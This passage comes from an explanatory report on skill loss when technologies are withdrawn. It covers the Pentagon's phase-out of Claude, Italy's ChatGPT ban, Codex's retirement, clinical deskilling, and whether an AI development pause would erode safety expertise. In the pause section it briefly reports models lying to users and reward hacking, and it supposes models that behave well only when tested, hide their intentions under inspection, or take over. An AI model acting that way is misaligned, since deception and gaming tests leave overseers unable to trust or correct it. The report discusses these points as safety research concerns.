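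The French reactor builders lacked the second condition, and their skills declined even though nuclear research in France continued. Keeping specialists in work is probably the most important of the three conditions for skills that depend on craft. It took almost no effort in the medical and biological cases, because psychiatrists had other patients and molecular biologists had other experiments. A welder who specialises in reactor parts has fewer alternatives, and a weapons designer has almost none, which is why stockpile stewardship was so expensive. If the skill is mostly personal, even a few remaining specialists can be enough, as with the psychedelic researchers who returned after thirty years.

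These cases are also a biased sample, because most withdrawn drugs never return, and nobody knows how many of those doctors could have learned to use safely. Clozapine and thalidomide came back because some patients had no good alternative and their doctors kept asking for the drugs. Without that demand, a technology might stay withdrawn, as nomifensine did, even if its dangers were just as manageable.

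## What happened when AI systems were taken away from their users?

Governments and companies have taken AI systems away from people who relied on them, sometimes with only a few days' notice. Most of these withdrawals were too short or too recent to cause much skill decay, but they give some idea of what users know about a particular system and how quickly people can manage without it. The largest case is the US military's removal of Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic.

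### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In late 2024 Claude became the first large language model cleared for the military's classified networks, and it was apparently the only one running there until early 2026. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes it as working more like a chatbot than an independent agent, with no connection to weapons. The military used it mainly to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Pentagon programmers also used a related tool, Claude Code, to write software.

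Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and talks failed. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, explain that Congress had meant this label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on a system.

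A memo of 6 March gave units a deadline of 2 September, 180 days later. An almost identical memo of 2 April restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. Units could apply to keep Claude longer, but only for critical work that had no alternative.

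Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in its war with Iran. On 10 September, two weeks after the original six months ended, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He expected the rest to move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

A federal judge ruled on 27 August that the government could not punish Anthropic by blacklisting it, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the blacklisting under a different law, and Anthropic petitioned against that decision on 13 October (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

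### What military users stood to lose

The military gave up only one supplier's model and went on using AI. Within hours of the February order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on the classified networks. By July the military's unclassified AI platform had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). So staff had plenty of chances to practise using language models in general.

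Users could lose their knowledge of Claude in particular, because every model makes its own kinds of mistake. *Scientific American* explains that people who had used Claude for months had learned by trial and error which requests it handled badly and which answers needed a second look. This knowledge is tacit, since few users would think to write it down. It is also part of safety practice, because an officer who doesn't know when to doubt a summary may act on a false one.

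Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, studies automation bias, the tendency of people to hand too much over to machines. Kahn expected "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias" while staff got used to Claude's replacement. Staff, especially those who had known Claude best, might keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the different ones the new model made.

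Kahn's prediction was modest and applied only to the early stages. A commentary in War on the Rocks also warned of automation bias, but added that people might trust the new models too little. It criticised a rule requiring new models to be put into use within 30 days, which leaves hardly any time to find out how they fail. Operators who discover the failures themselves may stop trusting a model and work around it.

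Both predictions assume that users had learned to judge Claude well, which is uncertain. Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic worried that people without the right training would use its tools. Company officials said they had not confirmed that Claude was reliable enough to compile target lists. They also couldn't see how the military was using it, and learned only afterwards that it had helped to plan the January raid into Venezuela. If many users had never known when to distrust Claude, they had less skill to lose when they changed models.

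### Testimony and measurement

Much of the evidence about what happened next comes from anonymous sources. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) draws on Reuters interviews in March with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors. One official said staff were now doing some of the data searches Claude had done by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers complained that they would lose the agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) they had built to search large amounts of data. A contractor said Grok, xAI's rival model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

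These people spoke within three weeks of the order, when few of them could have had time to learn a replacement. They described lost output and wasted work, and none of them reported a mistake caused by trusting a new model too much. The contractor who complained about Grok had evidently noticed its errors, which suggests that this person did not trust it too much.

By September the official account was that the change had gone very well. Michael said that users of Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. But Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong reason to say so. An unnamed official told Vincent that Claude, on a computer at home, could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official blamed the government's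 platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of losing Claude.

Kahn's prediction remains untested, since nobody seems to have published a comparison of errors, checking habits or output before and after the change. The Pentagon may not have the information to produce one. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that several agencies, including the Defense Department, were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

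Slightly more is known about how long it took to replace Claude. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in March that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. If Michael's figure is right, most of the work moved in little more than six months, and Maven moved well before that, even though its owner, Palantir, had to rebuild parts of the software. Michael's figure doesn't include the time users needed to get good at the new systems. No total cost seems to be public.

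Contractors with several suppliers faced less risk. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any one company's language model. Michael told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's leaders had been alarmed to learn how much they depended on a single provider, and he has since called that dependence a mistake. Some staff also delayed the change, hoping that the two sides would settle. This went against the spirit of the order, but it would have kept some people in practice with Claude if the ban had ended early.

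Knowledge of how one model behaves also goes out of date without a ban, because developers replace their models every few months and each new version can fail in new ways. Users who had kept Claude would have had to relearn some of its weaknesses by the autumn anyway. The removal meant they had to learn the weaknesses of an unfamiliar supplier's models all at once, during a war.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

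There are actual measurements from Italy, though over a much shorter time. On 31 March 2023, only four months after ChatGPT's release, the country's data protection authority announced that it was stopping ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, citing privacy failings and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked Italian users, made some changes, and restored the service on 28 April.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the ban affected programmers. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used hourly records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered.

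Many programmers probably lost a day or two finding another way to reach ChatGPT or another tool to use, so the recovery does not mean that Italians had learned to work without ChatGPT. The paper also found a significant increase in the use of tools for getting round internet blocks, based on Google searches and on traffic through Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Other AI coding assistants, such as GitHub Copilot, stayed available.

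The second paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), tracked the quantity and quality of code written by more than 36,000 users. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on more routine tasks. These results are harder to reconcile with a general collapse in output.

The second paper is the more reliable of the two because its sample is larger, and the 50% figure from the first is weak evidence on its own. The improvement among beginners is surprising. It may have happened because the ChatGPT of early 2023 often produced faulty code, which experienced programmers could spot and beginners could not. If so, experienced programmers gained more from the tool because they already had the skill to check its code.

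Neither paper provides evidence that people forgot skills. People who had used ChatGPT for at most four months still knew how to program, and a drop that disappears in two days is a temporary disruption. A ban today could have a larger effect, because programmers now hand over much more of their work to AI and some have never worked without it.

### Codex and experiments that nobody can repeat

Safety researchers depend on AI systems differently from other users because they also study them. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users of Codex, its code-writing model, three days' notice that it would shut off access. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. Without the model, nobody could rerun the experiments to check those results.

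In one of the studies, which was about safety, Neil Perry and colleagues gave people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an assistant based on Codex (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022). Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Repeating the study on a newer model would still be useful, but if the results differed, researchers could not go back to Codex to find out whether the models had improved or the original finding had been a fluke.

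After the protests, OpenAI said that researchers could apply to keep using Codex through a special programme. It later retired the model altogether. The researchers did not lose their skills, and their methods are still in print. The model they lost is like the microbe collections that some curators reportedly destroyed after the anthrax laws. Nobody can recreate a trained model from a description of it, and even the developer would be unlikely to get exactly the same model by training it again.

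Preventing this kind of loss costs little, because a model is a set of files. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was the value of research on past models. But the promise lapses if the company closes, and outside researchers can't use the stored weights unless the company lets them run the model.

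Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but said the next month that paying customers could still use it and that developers could ask for access. Other companies decide case by case whether to keep old models available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying customers within days after many of them complained, and removed it again in February 2026.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid the problem because nobody can recall the copies. Researchers who want their work to be repeatable have a good reason to use them. But the strongest models are mostly closed, and the problems that worry safety researchers most may appear first in those.

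### Endoscopists who became worse without AI

In the cases so far, people lost skills because they stopped using a technology. People can also lose an older skill by using a new technology that does the work for them, and they may not notice until they lose access to it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems can now analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

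The usual measure of a doctor's skill at colonoscopy is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Douglas Corley and colleagues studied about 315,000 colonoscopies in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (2014). Each percentage-point increase in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk that the patient would develop bowel cancer before the next examination was due.

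*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether they used AI, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared the three months before the introduction of AI with the three months after.

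| Period | AI in use? | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, about a fifth of its earlier level. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, but its size is very uncertain. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive without them.

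The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, who works on medical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres had also become much busier. The number of colonoscopies rose 74%, from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second, and doctors find fewer adenomas when they are tired or hurried, whether or not they use AI.

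The bottom row of the table supports Osmani's doubt, because doctors using the AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan et al., 2023) pooled 21 randomised trials and found that AI raised the detection rate from 35.9% to 44.0%, an increase of nearly a quarter. If the Polish doctors had kept their old skill and got the same benefit, their detection rate with AI would have been about 35%. Either they became worse at colonoscopy in general, or something else, such as workload, lowered detection in every examination.

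The speed of the fall is also a reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. They had years of practice and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Studies of skill decay give little reason to expect experts who practise that often to lose a fifth of their performance in three months. A change in attention could happen that quickly, and it might also be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study did not follow the doctors after a permanent withdrawal of AI, so it can't show whether their old detection rate would return.

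### Losing a skill through use

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to take over when something goes wrong, but deprives them of the practice they need to do it. Airline pilots are an obvious group to test, because autopilots do most of their flying. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use.

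The pilots' hand control and their habit of scanning the instruments were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental side of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Arthur and colleagues also found that people lose mental skills more than physical ones. This is a problem because good hand control doesn't help a pilot who hasn't noticed that an instrument is wrong.

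People who start with an AI tool may never acquire the older skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, the same students did 17% worse than those who had never had it. Students whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints and held back the answers did about as well in the exam as those with no chatbot, so the design of a tool can prevent most of the harm.

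Using an AI system keeps people skilled at using it, but may weaken their ability to do the task without it, which they may need to catch the system's mistakes. If so, restricting AI would leave users less practiced with the system but more practiced at the work it had been doing for them. The first weeks without it could still be dangerous, and more so the longer people had relied on it, because they would have to do that work when their skill at it was weakest.

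People can maintain the older skill without giving up the new tool. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Hospitals could likewise schedule colonoscopies without AI and track the results. But working without AI on alternating days evidently did not keep the Polish doctors' detection rate from falling. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may need deliberate training in searching for adenomas, with feedback on what they missed.

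## Would a pause in AI development erode the ability to make AI safe?

A pause in AI development would affect the people who build AI systems and try to make them safe more than the people who use them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the strongest public model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory stopped. No country has halted AI development, so nobody can measure what a halt does to safety research. The evidence consists of arguments, a mathematical model and a recent delay at one company.

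### Four things a pause could stop

AI safety research includes alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside models) and testing. How much of this research a pause would interrupt depends on which activities it stops.

| What stops | What people no longer practise | What they can still practise |
|---|---|---|
| Training larger models | Running the biggest training jobs, and examining models stronger than today's | Studying, testing and modifying existing models |
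| Releasing new models | Seeing how the public uses and misuses them | Training, and testing inside the company |
| Research on AI methods | Inventing and teaching new training methods, possibly including safer ones | Using and testing existing models |
| Running existing models | All hands-on work with those models | Theory, and work on whatever smaller models remain |

The 2023 letter asked only for a stop to larger training runs, and safety researchers could still do most of their daily work during such a pause. They would lose the most if existing models were switched off, and so would users like those who lost access to Claude or ChatGPT.

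### Belrose's case for feedback

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make alignment research worse. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they have to watch it fail, fix it and try again. A pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought was already fairly well aligned. Wildavsky similarly claimed that people learn safety through trials.

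Belrose added that alignment can hardly advance while work on capabilities (what models are able to do) stands still. Belrose's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. This method turned language models into helpful assistants by making them both better behaved and more useful.

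Belrose cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy problems. Belrose argued that this work produced little of use and spread several misleading ideas, and that a pause would bring back those conditions.

The comparison is weak because researchers before 2020 had nothing suitable to study, whereas a pause today would leave them with every existing model, including many far stronger than GPT-4. But the history supports a narrower worry, that people who stop running experiments become too sure of their theories. Veteran weapons designers had the same fear about younger colleagues who had never seen a test result differ from a computer program's prediction.

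Much therefore depends on whether existing models give researchers enough to study. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe several problems that developers had failed to fix. Users could easily trick models into producing forbidden material. Models also lied to users and exploited flaws in how tasks were marked to get good scores, which is called "reward hacking".

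Belrose would not count the tricks as a failure of alignment, since people can also manipulate a loyal human assistant. But a model that lies or cheats fails Belrose's own standard, which is that an assistant tries its hardest to do what its operator wants. Researchers also can't yet say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. They could work on all of these problems for years without needing a stronger model.

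They could not study problems that appear only in stronger models. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to be of this kind, and think people might not survive the first failure. Belrose accepted that people might get only one chance if AI improved in sudden jumps, but expected gradual progress, with each model only a little stronger than the last, so that researchers could learn from it safely. The two sides disagree more about whether people would survive the next failure than about the value of feedback.

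### Where the work would go

Belrose also predicted that a pause would move work elsewhere. Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, and the researchers who cared least about safety would be the first to join companies in countries that hadn't paused. At home, safety researchers might need official approval for any experiment that could also make models more capable. Kurzweil had said much the same about a ban on nanotechnology.

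Secret AI work would be harder to hide than underground psychedelic therapy was, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a leading AI chip, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

If the United States paused alone, its rivals could openly continue development. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years. After that, safety researchers in the paused countries would be studying weaker models than the ones that threatened them, even if they had lost none of their skills.

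Better chips could also make the end of a pause dangerous. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, after a ten-year pause that restricted training but not chip development, developers could buy sixteen times as much computing power for the same money. If governments lifted the restriction suddenly, developers could train much stronger models almost at once, and safety researchers would face them after ten years of working on old ones. This is probably the most serious way a pause could leave people unprepared. Governments could reduce the danger by lifting the limits gradually, though Belrose doubted they would manage it well.

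### Would a short pause stay short?

How much people forget during a pause depends on how long it lasts. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would impose legal limits with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

Some past moratoriums ended quickly. Barnett's examples include the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments and the 2014 pause on virus research. Others, such as the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground and the restrictions on human cloning, became lasting bans. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power after Fukushima was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out.

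These examples don't show that governments usually extend a pause. Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, so in 2011 it largely returned to an earlier policy. But the "quickly lifted" virus pause lasted more than three years, and the US government introduced a broader one in 2025.

Barnett argues more convincingly that a pause could be hard to end. Nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe, because it might hide its intentions even under close inspection. If the law required such proof before a pause could end, one planned for six months could last for decades. Governments might also become more reluctant to end it as unused computing power built up.

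A long pause would erode much more skill than a short one. If the teams that train the largest models lost experience as fast as Lockheed did, they would keep 78% of it after six months but only 9% after five years. Lockheed's losses came largely from layoffs, so an AI company that kept its staff should do better. But a company is unlikely to keep a training team together for ten years with no models to train.

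### The case for a long halt

People who want a long halt agree that safety research needs more time, but think it needs much more than six months. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at all mental work) until 2040. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains the group's view that only many years of slowdown could make the risk very small. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal.

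Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose definition of alignment Belrose had used, also wants a pause. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants development to stop until alignment and security are much better. If that forecast is even roughly right, the skill people might lose during a year's pause matters much less than the danger they would avoid.

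The most detailed plan is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training by the number of calculations it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with inspectors' written approval and approved methods only |
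| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and similar work |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned, with similar exceptions possible |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. During a pause, people could keep running these models on monitored chips and adjust them with moderate amounts of further training. Safety researchers could therefore still study models larger than any new one most people could legally train.

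The limits on research are more drastic. The draft restricts work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Officials would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Countries could not fund, supervise, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

Scher and colleagues call these restrictions regrettable but necessary. They cite an estimate that, because of better algorithms, the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, a limit on training runs would soon be useless, and ordinary home computers might eventually become dangerous.

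The ban on teaching would deliberately let skill at building stronger AI die out, much as some supporters of nuclear disarmament want weapons skills to fade. It would also stop chip research, which would greatly reduce the danger of a sudden jump when the pause ends.

A ban on research could also cause some safety knowledge to disappear. A new alignment method often changes how developers train a model, and if it also makes the model more capable, officials might restrict it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would have been a difficult case. Researchers could freely test new methods only on models small enough to train on sixteen H100 chips in about a week. To use a new method on a larger model, they would need officials to add it to a list of approved methods. Belrose's claim that alignment and capabilities are hard to separate is therefore a much stronger objection to a ban on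 research than to a limit on training runs.

Starting a pause later could also hinder safety researchers more. In 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research. They warned that once models could, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how developers trained new ones. The tightest restrictions would then apply to the strongest models, which safety researchers would most want to study.

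The draft says roughly when the halt could end. One suggested condition is that the alignment field has a record of solving its problems over several years, which is vaguer than the plan that ended the recombinant DNA moratorium. If the halt weakened alignment research, this condition would take longer to meet. Lost skill would therefore prolong the halt rather than cause an accident, as long as governments could enforce it. If enforcement failed, people would face stronger AI with a weaker safety field.

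### Gan's model of a pause

A pause adds months in which existing AI could do harm, but researchers may use those months to make later AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) combines the two effects in one formula. It models an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to beating top experts at almost every mental task, and it defines catastrophe as people permanently losing control of AI.

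The model measures danger as a hazard, which is the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A probability of 75% corresponds to a total hazard, H, of 1.386. Some of this hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in the world, and it accumulates each month the model is there. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger model. A pause stops these advances, but existing models continue to add to the hazard.

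If developers pause for D months and then carry on exactly as they would have done, the cumulative hazard changes by

ΔH = −[(1 − e^(−mD))/m] × (mA − w)

- A is the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead when the pause begins.
- w is the monthly hazard of waiting, at the start of the pause.
- m is the monthly growth in safety knowledge. If m is 0.05, each month of the pause makes all later AI about 5% less dangerous.

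The formula is the hazard added during the pause minus the hazard removed after it. During the pause, the monthly hazard starts at w and shrinks as researchers learn, so waiting adds w(1 − e^(−mD))/m in total. After the pause, the new knowledge multiplies all the remaining hazard by e^(−mD), which removes A(1 − e^(−mD)).

Suppose A is 1.386, w is 0.02 and the pause lasts six months. With m at 0.05, waiting adds about 0.10 to the cumulative hazard, but what researchers learn cuts the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 1.027. The total is therefore about 1.13, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 68%.

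If people forget faster than they learn during a pause, as the argument about lost skill claims, m is negative. At m = −0.02, each month of the pause makes all later AI about 2% more dangerous. Waiting adds a hazard of 0.13 and the remaining hazard grows to 1.56, which together raise the probability of catastrophe to about 82%. Without any forgetting, waiting would still have raised it to 78%, so lost knowledge accounts for slightly more than half of the increase.

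| Monthly change in safety knowledge (m) | Probability of catastrophe after a 6-month pause | After a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 68% | 61% |
| 0.014 (break-even) | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 78% | 80% |
| −0.02 | 82% | 87% |

The values of w and m in this example are illustrations, not estimates by Gan, whose formula covers only cases in which m is zero or positive. The case with a negative m also assumes that people never regain what they forgot. They probably would after a short pause, as the aircraft workers did after their strikes, so the example exaggerates the harm.

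A pause reduces the risk only if m is greater than w divided by A, which is about 1.4% a month here. A pause can therefore increase the risk even while people are still learning, if they learn too slowly to offset the danger of waiting.

Gan's own numbers are much more favourable to a pause. With w at 0.00235 and m at 0.086, a twelve-month pause at the start cuts the probability from 75% to 40%. But both percentages come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan chose m to reproduce them, so they are not independent evidence that a pause would work. Other forecasts and surveys that Gan cites put the danger from AI between 5% and 25%, though their questions differed somewhat.

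Nobody has measured m, but it should depend heavily on what a pause stops. Gan assumes that safety knowledge would grow at half its usual speed if a company gave all its computing power to customers, because staff would still learn from the models in use. If the company moved its capability researchers' computing power to safety instead, knowledge would grow about twice as fast as usual. Gan also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that safety researchers can get much more done with current models than they could with earlier ones. For m to be negative, safety researchers would have to leave or lose access to models. A limit on training runs would not cause either by itself, but a badly designed ban on research might.

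The paper also accounts for Belrose's point that stronger models teach researchers more. If safety research became three times as productive over the 18 months, the best time for a twelve-month pause would still be the beginning. Waiting is better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as AI advances. The best time to start is then after about nine months, which gives a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. In this scenario, Belrose's point is a reason to delay the pause rather than skip it. By about month 16, pausing to learn at the usual speed is no longer worthwhile, because existing models are already so dangerous and so little of the hazard lies ahead.

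### Anthropic's six-week delay

The closest real example began in November 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that companies should slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Smaller-scale research continued.

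This delays only one training run, so it is hardly a pause. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The delay gives people little opportunity to forget anything, because existing models are still running and researchers still have experiments to do. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment, so more people at Anthropic are now practising safety work. Some may be new to it, and Lockheed's experience suggests that people who change jobs need time to become productive.

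The delay probably also gains very little time. One company starting late would hardly slow the field, since rivals carry on and Anthropic's own research continues. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei defending six weeks as very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company could indeed lose much of its lead in six weeks while doing little to slow everyone else.

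Gan's formula gives a rough upper limit on what six weeks could achieve. With the paper's numbers, a complete six-week halt by all leading developers at the start of the dangerous period would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 71%. Delaying one company's training run would do less. This estimate leaves out any useful work by the 100 transferred staff, which may matter more than the delay.

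Anthropic also promised not to use any new leading model for capability research for 14 days after training it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put such waiting periods into the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. For the same reason, they would lose almost no practice during a short wait.

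Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promised 14-day delay hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop rather than slow down slightly. A 14-day delay is too short to show whether a long pause would erode safety skills.

### Is pausing itself a skill?

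The delay does give Anthropic some practice at stopping. In July 2026 employees of several leading AI companies signed an open letter saying that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments must prepare that option now, because otherwise they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods.

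That seems right, because a pause involves several tasks that people could do badly. Managers have to decide when the evidence is serious enough to stop, find useful work for hundreds of people, and keep the models' weights secure. Governments have to check that rivals have stopped too, and somebody has to judge when it is safe to restart. Almost nobody in AI has done any of this on a large scale.

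Checking on rivals is probably the least developed of these abilities. The draft agreement would give countries 120 days to register their AI chips and move them to monitored sites. Scher and colleagues think those sites would at first need inspectors present continuously, because current chips lack secure ways to report what they are doing. They expect suitable technology to take another two to five years to develop. They also propose building up the agreement in stages, starting with measures that make AI work more transparent and help governments trust one another.

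The argument that people learn by doing therefore also supports trying small pauses. A company that has never delayed a training run is likely to handle an emergency stop badly. Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses applies to restrictions as well as to technologies. But Anthropic chose its own dates and did not have to check on anyone else, so its delay gave it practice in only the easier parts of pausing.

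Some pause plans also depend on keeping the ability to restart development. Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing if negotiations failed because China's government was determined to race. China would have less reason to negotiate if it thought American teams had scattered and could not resume quickly. States that gave up nuclear weapons but relied on being able to rebuild them would have the same problem.

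### Could saved weights, code and papers replace experienced staff?

AI developers can save more of their work than the laser builders or weapons makers could. Anyone who has a trained model's files, and the chips and software to run it, has a working copy. The team that restarted Fogbank production had records of a process but still had to make the material again. Code can also be written down, which is why volunteers could rebuild PGP from printed books.

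A laboratory that reopened after ten years could probably run its old models within days or weeks, if it had kept working hardware. Training a better one would be harder. New staff could see from the code what their predecessors had done, but perhaps not why they had rejected other settings or how they had recognised a failing run. After a long halt, engineers might also have to adapt the code to different chips. Nobody has tested how long a new team would need with only the files and papers, and companies that keep their methods secret would leave fewer papers than the laser builders had.

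Safety work probably depends even more on judgement. A saved test can show that a model gives the right answers, but someone still has to decide whether the test measures the right thing. A model could pass by behaving well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Staff who have seen such a result turn out wrong are more likely to suspect the next one, and may find it hard to pass on that suspicion in writing.

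The saved models might help with retraining. A model that can do AI research could explain old code and train new staff, which weapons drawings could not do. But beginners would find it hard to tell when the model was wrong, and relying on an AI system to teach people how to check AI systems is risky if that system is badly aligned. Models are therefore more likely to shorten the retraining than to make experienced people unnecessary.

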